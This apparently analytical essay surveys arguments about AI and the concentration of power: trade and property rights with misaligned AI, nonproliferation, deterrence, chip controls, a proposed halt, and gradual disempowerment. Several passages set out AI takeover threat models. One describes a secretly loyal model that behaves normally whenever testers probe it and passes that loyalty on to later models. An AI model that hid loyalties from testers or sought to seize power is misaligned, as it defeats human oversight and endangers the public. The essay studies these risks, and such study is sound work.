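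The Foresight authors expect voluntary trades to leave both sides better off. The reader's other objection is that people make systematic mistakes, which a much smarter partner could exploit. For example, a woman might sell her share of an asteroid to an AI in return for lifetime access to a game that she finds almost impossible to stop playing. She would have consented to the deal and might never complain, so judging it bad for her requires a standard for what is good for her that goes beyond her consent. The reader argued that anyone who could work out such a standard in general would already have solved the key parts of value alignment, which voluntary trade was supposed to make unnecessary.

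Legislatures ban fraud, restrict gambling and let buyers cancel some contracts without a complete theory of what is good for people. Similar rules might catch the crudest AI swindles. But existing rules work partly because regulators are about as clever as swindlers and can write a new rule when someone finds a loophole. People could use AI advisers to check each deal, but they would then depend on the advisers' values.

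It can also be hard to say which interactions are voluntary. McCluskey gives the example of waste heat from computers. A large enough population of AI systems would warm the Earth to the point of restricting biological life, without attacking anyone or asking humans for permission.

### A law that leaves people out

Hanson answered such fears by arguing that robots would keep a law that also protected them from one another. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he extended the argument in reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned that powerful AI with the wrong values would bring disaster. Hanson wrote that people already live in peace with foreigners whose values they don't share, and that this depends far more on commitments and monitoring than on empathy. He also advised people to live intermingled with robots, so that many alliances would include members of both groups.

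Assadi has developed this into a detailed theory of why strong parties respect weak ones' property. Alaska's wealth totals roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 American states could amend the Constitution to take it, and Alaska could not stop them by force. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because taking it would make everyone else fear being next and stop working and investing. AI systems that owned property would have the same reason to leave people's property alone, even after human labor had become worthless.

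Assadi therefore wants the law to let AI systems own property. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make a similar proposal. They expect human-level AI to be misaligned by default, which would put it in strategic competition with people. They argue that if AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue, both sides could profit from many small deals and would have more to lose from violence. Assadi points out that their proposal assumes AI systems will want to buy human labor.

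Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AI systems could respect one another's property without respecting anyone else's, just as a farmer can take a hen's eggs without his neighbors thinking him a thief. AI systems might also have better grounds for trust than reputation, because they might be able to inspect one another's minds or jointly build another AI to represent them all. People could not safely join such a deal, because they could not tell an honest design from a trick. The supplement compares human ownership of the future to a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, which the mice make by running across a board marked with the options. The human residents would soon take over, though nobody could predict exactly when.

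AI systems may also have less need for law in general. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, a 2024 lecture at the University of Oxford, traced the value of law to human limitations. People can process only so much information, favor some people over others, and struggle to coordinate in large groups. Agents without these limitations would have less reason to value the rule of law.

Much depends on whether AI systems would see the expropriation of humans as a precedent. Expropriating Alaska would alarm people in Nevada because the two states have so much in common, but "humans only" is a much clearer boundary, so AI systems might not fear being next. History gives the critics some support, since settlers in many colonies took land from native peoples while their own titles stayed secure. Assadi replies that such seizures were often costly. When Andrew Jackson's government broke its treaties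 with the Cherokees and removed them to Oklahoma, other tribes trusted American promises less, which worsened a series of expensive wars, though the settlers still kept their own property.

Assadi concedes that total expropriation probably did benefit the colonizers of Tasmania. The Tasmanians had been isolated for about 12,000 years, had lost most of their technology, and had no authorities the British could negotiate with. The settlers killed many of them and sent the survivors to a penal colony. Assadi concludes that people would be in most danger if they suddenly faced a powerful and sharply separate society of AI systems. If many kinds of AI gradually joined organizations that included people, a coalition of all machines against all humans would be harder to form. This is close to Hanson's advice about living intermingled.

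Assadi acknowledges that the argument fails if one AI surpasses everybody else, because that AI would have no partners to frighten. Assadi puts the chance of a sudden, self-reinforcing explosion in AI software at 5 to 10 percent. The estimate starts from the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress keeps accelerating if this number is above one and dies out if it is below. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that the number for AI has recently been above one, but expects a shortage of new chips and data to slow any explosion. Assadi admits that the measurements are extremely noisy, and a reader who thinks an explosion is likely should put much less faith in property rights.

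AI systems might not need to break the law. If they could vote, they would soon outnumber human voters and could change it. For example, a tax based on what each plot of land could earn in its most profitable use might bankrupt people whose apartments could instead hold a few hundred server racks.

### Bargaining without useful labor

The usual economic reason for optimism is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose a machine can make 100 chips or 100 songs an hour, and a person can make one chip or five songs. The machine gives up one chip for each song it makes, so it gains by buying songs for less than one chip. At a price just under one chip, the person can earn nearly five chips an hour by writing songs.

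But people also use land and energy. If the resources that keep this person alive could instead run a second machine, that machine would make 100 chips an hour. Hanson himself noted that when cars replaced horses, most horses could not earn enough to cover their upkeep. As *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* argues, comparative advantage gives an AI a reason to trade with people who already have some protection, but does not itself protect anyone.

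Yudkowsky makes the same argument about sunlight in his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, but he compares hoping that superintelligences would spare it to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune. Offering Arnault an Oreo in return wouldn't help, because he can buy one for less elsewhere.

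Thompson gives a formal model in which people can be fairly safe even if they are weak. The AI in the model gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own. Its best outcome is to steal the zinc and go unpunished, its second best is to buy it, and its worst is to steal it and be punished. If people would be better off punishing the theft than putting up with it, they will punish it, and the AI, foreseeing this, will buy the zinc.

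Thompson then weakens the people's position step by step. If they can't punish the AI but can flee to a rival AI, the AI takes less to avoid driving them away. If they have nowhere to go, a patient AI still leaves them enough to keep producing, as a sensible autocrat would. If the AI has no long-term stake in them, they can threaten to produce only what they need to survive, and the AI has to compensate them in advance for anything more. People fare worse at each step, but the worst outcome occurs only if they can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI ignores the future.

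In every case after the first, however, people are safe only because the AI wants what they will produce. If machines can produce more with the same resources, patience makes an AI more dangerous. The songwriter above produces at most five chips an hour with resources that a machine would use to produce 100. If the AI loses *C* chips by getting rid of the songwriter, it makes up the loss after *C*/95 hours. If *C* is a million, that takes a little over 14 months, which is a short delay for an AI that plans centuries ahead.

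Assadi's argument works only if the AI systems' loss of trust in one another keeps costing them chips. If it cost them more than 95 chips an hour for as long as they existed, they would never profit from expropriation. The ability to punish theft would also protect people whose labor was worthless, but that ability requires the same security whose strength is in dispute.

People will own nearly everything at first. *Give AIs a stake in the future*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, argues that AI companies could grow much faster by leasing factories and power from people than by building their own civilization in the desert. AI systems that accepted human law would therefore outcompete those that didn't, on this argument. This gives people leverage, but it will shrink as AI systems build their own factories and robots.

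*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* quotes a comparison of future humans to a landowning aristocracy living on the labor of AI systems. Landowners dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution, and many later lost that position to people with newer kinds of wealth. A comment on a related essay, *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, is optimistic about this precedent because many aristocrats benefited from industry and some became industrialists themselves. They could do so because they were as capable as the people overtaking them, but humans would be less capable than superintelligences and so would not have that option.

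### The trouble with relying on values

None of this proves that anyone can give a superintelligence good values. People have long disagreed about which values are good, and supporters of distributed security can point out that the rest of the world would have trouble checking which values the builder had chosen.

An early reply to Hanson's "Prefer Law To Values" argued that giving an AI all of human values may be the programmer's best protection against it. Everyone else, however, has to trust the programmer's judgment, goodness and competence, and would be better off with simple rules that they can check. People already hold companies to such rules. It is hard to find out whether a company gave its workers proper toilet breaks, but practically impossible to establish whether its policy on breaks was the best one by some agreed set of values. The reply conceded that values may matter most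 if the first AI is so powerful that only its programmer has any say.

A plan that puts one superintelligence in charge has a single point of failure. If its values have a 90 percent chance of being good, there is a 10 percent chance of losing everything, with nobody left to correct the mistake. McCluskey considers an alternative that combines good values with distributed power. Developers would build an enormous number of AI systems, each with roughly human values and its own random errors. If the errors were independent and the systems had equal bargaining power, the errors would cancel out. But McCluskey thinks expecting the errors to be mostly independent is wildly optimistic.

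Yudkowsky and Soares agree that nobody yet knows how to give a superintelligence good values, which is why they want the world to stop trying to build one. Hanson also saw almost no chance of getting values so right that people would receive everything they wanted, and he hoped that law would secure them a small share of a vast economy. A small share could be plenty, since one two-billionth of the Sun's output lights the Earth. An AI that cared about people only slightly might leave them that much without being legally required to. Yudkowsky and Soares think even this much care is unlikely. That may be their most important claim, because even slight and imperfect concern for people could provide most of what Hanson wanted from property law.

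## The case for keeping powerful AI in few hands

Even if somebody builds a superintelligence that cares about people, a rival company or a terrorist cell could still use a different AI to design a plague. Advocates of nonproliferation therefore want as few people and organizations as possible to have powerful AI.

### A black ball in the urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck and points out that people can't uninvent a technology.

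A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through metal between two sheets of glass. In that world, a government might close the physics departments, but students would wonder why, and some would guess right. It might confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide them. Among billions of people, hundreds would probably be willing to destroy a city out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual".

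Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world changes how it is governed. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. People have a wide range of motives, and states today cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes. Nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict, either.

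Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018) responded to an earlier version of Bostrom's paper in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*. He doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

If the hypothesis is true, improving people's characters won't help much. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent. If one person can end civilization, 500 willing people are nearly as dangerous as a thousand. Bostrom also recommends developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones, much as Buterin does, but this won't solve the problem if attack keeps its advantage over defense however far technology advances.

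That leaves much stronger policing and global governance. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software scans for signs of weapon-making, and officers intervene. It would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. He acknowledges that it could help despots, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative.

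A commenter on the forum essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that critics often misread Bostrom, who considers mass surveillance necessary only for some black balls, such as a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release. Narrower measures might contain other threats. For example, governments could have a few closely watched companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Advocates of nonproliferation want a similar arrangement for AI, in which ordinary people would use powerful systems through a supervised service and nobody would be free to download them.

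### Safe matches and fireproof buildings

Nielsen fears that faster science will produce cheap ways to kill. This leads Nielsen to a more extreme version of Bostrom's hypothesis, in which there may be a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and capable of ending humanity. Nielsen therefore concludes that making AI obedient or well-behaved is the wrong main goal.

A deep understanding of nature can serve almost any purpose. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern biology, and it also contributed to nuclear weapons. Similarly, an AI that understands viruses well enough to design gene therapies could help design a pandemic. Developers can train it to refuse, but others can cheaply undo that training, and armies and many open-source programmers will want models without such limits. Understanding reality is also a clear goal, whereas people will always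 disagree about which requests an AI should refuse. Nielsen therefore expects unrestricted systems to be easier to build than aligned ones.

Alignment research makes AI more attractive to customers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. Christiano began developing the method in the mid-2010s, partly out of concern for safety. The method later made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass audience, and ChatGPT's success helped start a very well-funded race toward superintelligence.

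In a June 2025 postscript, Nielsen denies wanting anyone to build unaligned AI. He accepts that a safe superintelligence would have to be aligned, but argues that companies will fund alignment anyway because it helps sell their products, so one more researcher can usually do more good elsewhere. He suggests asking whether a piece of work makes AI companies more powerful or builds up defenses and governance in the rest of society.

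Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, shares the premise of nonproliferation but draws a different conclusion. Nielsen compares aligning an AI to making matches safe. Americans protect themselves from fire mainly with better materials, building codes and smoke detectors, rather than with safer matches. This is expensive. By an estimate Nielsen cites, the country spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fires. Securing the world against misuse of AI would also require some surveillance, but Nielsen calls reliance on a trusted central authority "a single point of failure, and a recipe for authoritarianism". Nielsen would rather build the limits into the technology, for example by using encryption to screen DNA orders without exposing their contents, but admits that nobody yet knows how to do this in general.

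The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes objected that if one superintelligence is going to dominate the world, then aligning it is the goal. Nielsen replied that companies are likely to supply plenty of alignment. But by Nielsen's own account, markets supply safety well when customers notice the harm at once, as they do when a plane crashes, and badly when the harm stays hidden for years or falls on other people. The harm from an AI that behaved well until it had enough power to take over would stay hidden, which is a reason to doubt that companies would prevent it. Nielsen also concedes that society would be in real trouble if defense proved too difficult in even one field. That possibility is the main reason others want to restrict access.

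### Five holders or five thousand

The formula used earlier for would-be attackers also applies to the holders of a catastrophic capability. If each has a 0.1 percent chance of using it in any year, the chance that at least one of five holders does so is

1 − 0.999<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.5 percent

With 5,000 holders it is

1 − 0.999<sup>5,000</sup> ≈ 99 percent

To make 5,000 holders as safe as five, defenders would have to stop 99.9 percent of attempts. Vaccines and air filters might greatly reduce the damage from an engineered virus, but 99.9 percent is an extraordinary standard, and defenders would have to meet it for every such weapon. Even five holders would have about a 22 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over 50 years.

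This calculation counts only the risk that someone uses the weapon. A small group that alone held it could also rule everyone else by threatening to use it. Suppose the five holders together have a 2 percent chance each year of doing so. Their total risk rises from 0.5 percent to about 2.5 percent, and defenses would need to stop only about 99.5 percent of attempts for 5,000 holders to be equally safe. If the chance of abuse is 10 percent a year, defenses would need to stop about 98 percent. Even someone who deeply distrusts the people in charge therefore has a strong reason to limit access, as long as the weapon is this destructive and defenses would stop far fewer than 98 percent of attempts.

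The sum treats tyranny and mass death as equally bad, but many people would consider one worse than the other. It also assumes that the number of holders doesn't affect how each one behaves. Governments can screen and guard a few laboratories, which may make each one less dangerous. But rivalry may make a small group more dangerous. Bostrom describes a "safe first strike", in which whoever attacks first escapes almost unharmed. That would make the Hobbesian trap far worse, so a world with only two holders could be very dangerous.

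Keeping the number at five also takes work. The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* points out that better algorithms steadily lower the cost of training an AI of any given ability. More and more people could then afford a dangerous one, and policing them would become more intrusive and less effective.

### Deterrence among a few states

The best-known plan for limiting access is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They would let technologies spread freely where defense has the advantage, and restrict those that are catastrophic and favor attackers. But they oppose letting any one country have a monopoly on advanced AI.

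Suppose the United States gathered its best researchers and chips in a desert compound to build a superintelligence before anyone else. China could see the compound by satellite. If the project succeeded, China would be at America's mercy, and if the Americans lost control of the machine, everyone might die. Either prospect would give China good reason to stop the project. It could bribe an insider to corrupt the training data, hack the cooling system or, as a last resort, fire missiles. Burying the data center would make construction take three to five times as long, and China could sabotage the project in the meantime.

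Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat of sabotage already exists on both sides. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every great power knows that rivals will sabotage any attempt at dominance, none should seriously attempt it. To keep the standoff from becoming a war, they want governments to agree on how serious each kind of sabotage is, build data centers far from cities, and let inspectors check that ordinary AI services are what they appear to be.

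This is a strong argument against trying for a monopoly, but deterrence by sabotage could easily fail. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after a visible attack, whereas a saboteur has to act before the rival succeeds, when nobody knows how close the rival is. China might act too soon and start a war over a harmless data center, or wait until its threat is worthless. The decisive step might also be a better algorithm running on existing chips, which satellites couldn't detect. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine a rival's code and report only whether it broke the rules, but they call this speculative.

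Even a stable standoff would protect governments only from one another. China's threat to destroy an American data center would not protect Americans if their own government used AI against them.

### Who may have the chips

States can deter other states, but threats may not deter a doomsday cult. Hendrycks and colleagues would therefore keep dangerous AI out of such groups' hands by guarding the files that contain trained models, training the models to refuse harmful requests and controlling AI chips. Chips are probably the easiest of these to control, because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Hendrycks and colleagues would treat them like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a license that records each chip, its buyer and any later transfer. Inspectors would visit data centers to check the chips against these records, and the chips could report their location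 and shut down if they are smuggled abroad.

The United States already requires licenses for some chips, though mainly to slow China. Chinese companies had been getting around earlier limits by using Nvidia chips in foreign data centers. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). The Business Times cited unnamed sources who said the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it entirely lost access to chips in foreign data centers (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026).

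Chip controls can probably slow a competitor considerably. But they cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and they will become less effective as algorithms improve. A great power may also see controls aimed at it as a bid for dominance, which Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage. Denying chips to terrorists carries no such risk, because all the great powers want to keep chips from them.

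Other proposals would control the finished models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). It was not law as of early December 2026. Schiff had also endorsed placing independent monitors inside AI companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (press release from Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

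Such laws could restrain companies, but someone would also have to restrain the officials. A government that could block every private model while using any model it liked in its own army and police would gain power over everyone else. A rule about releases also doesn't cover a model that a company keeps for its own use. Buterin's emergency switch would at least bind armies as well as companies. Independent monitors might provide a similar check if they reported to Congress and the courts as well as the president.

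### A halt run by two governments

Another way to prevent a monopoly on superintelligence is to make sure that nobody has it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose halting its development until developers can proceed safely, which might take decades. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so they want both countries to lead a worldwide coalition.

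The agreement would limit how much computation anyone could use to train a model, measured in FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Coalition must approve and monitor it |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are strict enough to have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about four times the maximum. Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored site than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Those chips were worth about $500,000 in 2025. People could go on using existing AI. The coalition would also ban research that might lead to superintelligence or make cheating easier, and would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. If a country refused to join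 and continued its project, the coalition could impose sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt the project.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary halt would fail, because armies want the abilities it would ban and each side would suspect the other of cheating. Scher and colleagues agree that neither side would trust the other, which is why so much of their plan concerns inspection. Large training runs need thousands of specialized chips, which are hard to hide. But algorithms keep improving, so models trained within the limits would be more capable each year, and the coalition might have to keep lowering the limits and banning more research. Scher and colleagues say their plan would have been technically sufficient when they wrote it, but that further AI progress could undermine it and that the political will didn't yet exist.

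The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, with no higher authority over them. Scher and colleagues admit that this creates some risk of authoritarianism, but they think the present course creates more. Compared with a monopoly, the agreement would also limit what dictators could do if they captured the council. They would control inspectors and a list of banned research, which would be bad, but they would have no superintelligence with which to make their rule permanent. Both governments would also have less reason to attack each other, because neither would be about to win a race to superintelligence.

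### Trusting whoever wins

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* considers a plan that would give the United States and China much more power. They would build superintelligence, stop anyone else from building it, and let the public use versions that could not make weapons. The post argues that defenders have to prepare for every possible attack because an attacker needs only one that works. For example, an attacker who expects one pandemic to be contained can release two at once.

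The post argues that most people might live well under such a monopoly. Superintelligence would make goods so cheap that a few generous rulers could support everyone at little cost. These rulers could also protect the public from less generous ones by threatening to retaliate, much as North Korea's nuclear weapons deter the far stronger United States.

A reply to the post draws the opposite lesson from the North Korean example. The country's weapons protect its rulers, while its citizens, who have nothing to threaten those rulers with, live under terrible oppression. The reply argues that many people enjoy power over others, often more than they enjoy being generous. It also argues that ordinary people gained a voice in politics once a peasant with a gun could kill a knight, and that cheap weapons that let the weak hurt the strong would therefore be welcome.

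The reply is persuasive about rulers but less so about weapons. A peasant can use a gun to threaten one particular knight, but a plague would also kill the peasant's neighbors, and one person could release it without anyone else's consent. Weapons like that would give ordinary people little bargaining power and much reason to fear one another.

In the 2026 debate about AI that answers to one person or a small group, the defender of concentrated power argued that secure power would improve the person who held it. Past rulers had rivals who might kill them, and competing for power made them worse. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have nothing to fear, could make everyone rich almost for free, and could get honest advice at any time. Since most people care at least a little about others, such a ruler would probably become kinder over the years. The defender put the risk of a very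 bad outcome at 1 to 10 percent.

No human has ever had such security, so there is no direct evidence that it would have this effect. The winner of a struggle for absolute power is unlikely to be a typical person. Rulers who dislike honest advice could order the AI to flatter them. A 10 percent risk of a bad ruler would equal the chance of extinction that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable, and nobody could remove that ruler.

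The ruler would also have to survive long enough to become secure. Until then, other countries could destroy the data centers, and they would know their time to do so was running out. A joint American and Chinese monopoly would remove the most dangerous rivalry, but Russia, India, France and several other countries have nuclear weapons too. The two governments would be asking them to accept permanent inferiority and trust promises nobody could enforce.

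Nielsen suggests studying why the United States military, despite its power, has never staged a coup. Part of the reason may be that its generals have always needed many people to carry out their orders.

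## The case that power concentration is one danger among several

Many researchers take the danger of AI concentrating power very seriously but don't think it is the whole of AI risk. For example, generals who commanded AI systems instead of soldiers could attempt a coup even in a country that has never had one. In *Extreme power concentration*, the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours ranks power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but ranks a takeover by AI systems themselves higher. People who hold this position expect AI to bring several dangers with different causes, and they warn that a remedy for one may make another worse.

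### How a small group could take over

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could help a small group seize a government. AI could replace the people whose refusal to take part would stop a coup. It could also have hidden loyalties, and the plotters might have exclusive access to the best systems. Hadshar develops the same ideas in the 80,000 Hours guide.

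Large undertakings have so far needed many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders have to convince these people that the work is good, or at least acceptable. AIs doing the work might not need convincing, and a coup might not take many AIs. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

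The simplest way to prepare such a coup would be to train military AI to obey the head of state rather than the law. A legislature could object if it knew how the army trained its systems, but a hidden loyalty would be much harder to catch. Suppose a few executives at the leading AI company secretly train a model to serve them, but to behave normally in every situation that a tester is likely to try. The company uses this model to help build the next one, and the model passes the loyalty on. Several generations later, the army buys a system from the company, tests it carefully, finds nothing wrong and uses it, which gives the executives secret control of part of the army.

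Exclusive access would make the loyalty even harder to find, because outsiders would have to examine the system using weaker AI. It might also give the plotters by far the best hacking and strategic abilities in the country.

All this is speculative. Armies have good reasons to test their weapons, but a government afraid of losing a war may deploy AI before testing it properly. Mature democracies almost never have coups, but that record comes entirely from a time when coups needed human helpers.

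A plotter would also have to trust the AI. If the AI had goals of its own, it could keep the power it had seized, and the plotter would already have sidelined the officers who might have stopped it. Fear of this may deter some plotters, but any who went ahead would raise the risk of an AI takeover as well as a human one.

A company might also gain control without a coup, by getting rich enough. No company today earns as much as 1 percent of world output. Suppose an AI company reached 1 percent and then doubled its output every year, while everyone else's grew by 3 percent. It would match the rest of the world combined after about seven years and produce 99 percent of the total after about 14. It is a lot to assume that the company would keep its monopoly on the best AI for 14 years and that no government would tax it heavily, break it up or seize it in that time.

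Governments would have time to respond only if they understood what was happening. 80,000 Hours imagines an American president who wants to block a merger between two giant AI companies. A powerful council, whose AI systems all come from one of the companies, forecasts economic collapse if the president goes ahead. Voters ask their own AI advisers, most of which come from the same two companies, and hear that the merger is good for the country. The proposal to block the merger is quietly dropped.

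### Losing power that nobody seized

People could lose their influence even if nobody plotted against them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because they need people to do the work. For over a century, about 60 percent of American output has gone to pay for labor. Workers spend that money on things they want, which gives companies a reason to make those things.

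Governments likewise need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and this has given them reasons to educate people and extend political rights. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less. They can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal, and tend to be less responsive to everyone else. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, a democracy might come to resemble an oil state.

Nobody has to want this outcome for it to happen. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that lets AI make faster decisions, and a country that keeps human officers may fear falling behind one that doesn't. The outcome could occur even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues think that intent alignment is not enough.

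They also doubt that one part of society can fix problems in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This makes up for lost wages, but it leaves citizens dependent on a government that no longer needs them. Culture may also lose a safeguard. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could go on spreading it.

In the milder version of this future, people are rich but no longer have much influence over the economy. In the worse version, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

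The share of income that goes to workers is worth watching. American employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to the International Business Times in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (December 2026). That put 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This is a different measure from the 60 percent above, and it can't show that AI is responsible, let alone that workers are losing political influence.

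Distributed security would do little about this kind of decline, because it protects people from attackers and there are none here. Spreading ownership of AI might do more, since owners would keep an income and some say in how companies use AI.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts leave out resistance. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society slides toward catastrophe without serious resistance. Jedlička points out that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money, which can cause it to fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless may organize against it long before it does.

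This is a fair criticism, and it makes a smooth decline less likely. But resistance works best while the economy and the army still need people, so it would have to come early. Jedlička doesn't expect resistance to make the transition safe. Jedlička argues that some of the most serious disruption may come from people's reactions to the prospect of advanced AI, as well as from the technology itself.

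### How experts rank the dangers

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

The experts rated severity only for risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause over the next five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. The experts rated each risk twice, first assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they were, and then assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

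| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe within five years | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or designing weapons | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Power centralization ranks near the top, but the survey isn't precise enough to clearly distinguish it from the risks ranked near it. The 95 percent confidence interval for its 18 percent figure is 12.1 to 24.8 percent, which includes every other figure in that column. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to pick their three greatest concerns, 26.8 percent chose weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5 percent chose power centralization.

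The experts thought precautions would more than halve the risk from competition but reduce the risk from power centralization by only about two-fifths. One of them called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organizations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

The comparison between risks is probably more reliable than the percentages. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and specialists tend to give disasters higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting. Losing $100 billion would also be much less severe than human extinction. The survey's definition of power centralization includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert could rate it highly out of concern about inequality, without expecting anyone to seize power.

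The dangers in the table need different remedies, even though several rows may describe the same underlying danger. For example, vaccines would help against an engineered plague but not against an executive with a secretly loyal army. Someone who thinks AI risk is mainly about power could still reasonably group these dangers together, because weapons and dangerous capabilities are frightening for the overwhelming power they might give somebody over others.

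### Several failures at once

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 post on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak considers how the arrival of advanced AI could go very badly. People might lose control of AI or misuse it to cause a catastrophe. A few people might use it to take over a democracy, or authoritarian countries might gain power over democratic ones. But he guesses that if things do go badly, the cause will be a "hot mess", in which many smaller failures combine.

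In one example, job losses turn the public against AI. Data center construction slows, and companies reserve their scarce computing power for their most lucrative clients. A terrorist group then uses AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The American government panics and restricts all new models to AI companies and national security agencies. China begins its own secret program. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

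One step toward this war is a security measure. The government restricts AI to stop terrorists, which concentrates power and makes its rival more afraid. Barak describes a general tradeoff between control, which helps against misuse, and distribution, which helps against concentrated power. Barak thinks neither extreme would work but is especially wary of plans that reserve the best AI for a few. This view suits OpenAI, which employs Barak and sells access to its models, but the tradeoff would exist anyway.

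Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that harm can also come from systems that all work as intended. Software that predicts crime may send more police to a neighborhood. Officers then record more crime there because more of them are looking, and the software responds by sending still more. Nobody has misused the software, and it has not tried to gain power.

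Großmann also cites a study by Shen and colleagues, who built teams of AI models that Anthropic had trained to follow its written principles. The teams were better than single models at reaching business goals but did worse on ethics. Großmann concludes that aligned systems do not necessarily form an aligned group. The evidence is only suggestive, because Shen and colleagues didn't establish that the individual models were fully aligned.

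Großmann also claims that nobody can guarantee that an AI system will stay aligned in every situation it may meet. The evidence includes mathematical results showing that no general method can check every possible program. Proofs about particular programs are still possible, as with the seL4 kernel, whose designers wrote it with a proof in mind. Today's large AI models are much harder to check because their inner workings come from training, not from line-by-line design.

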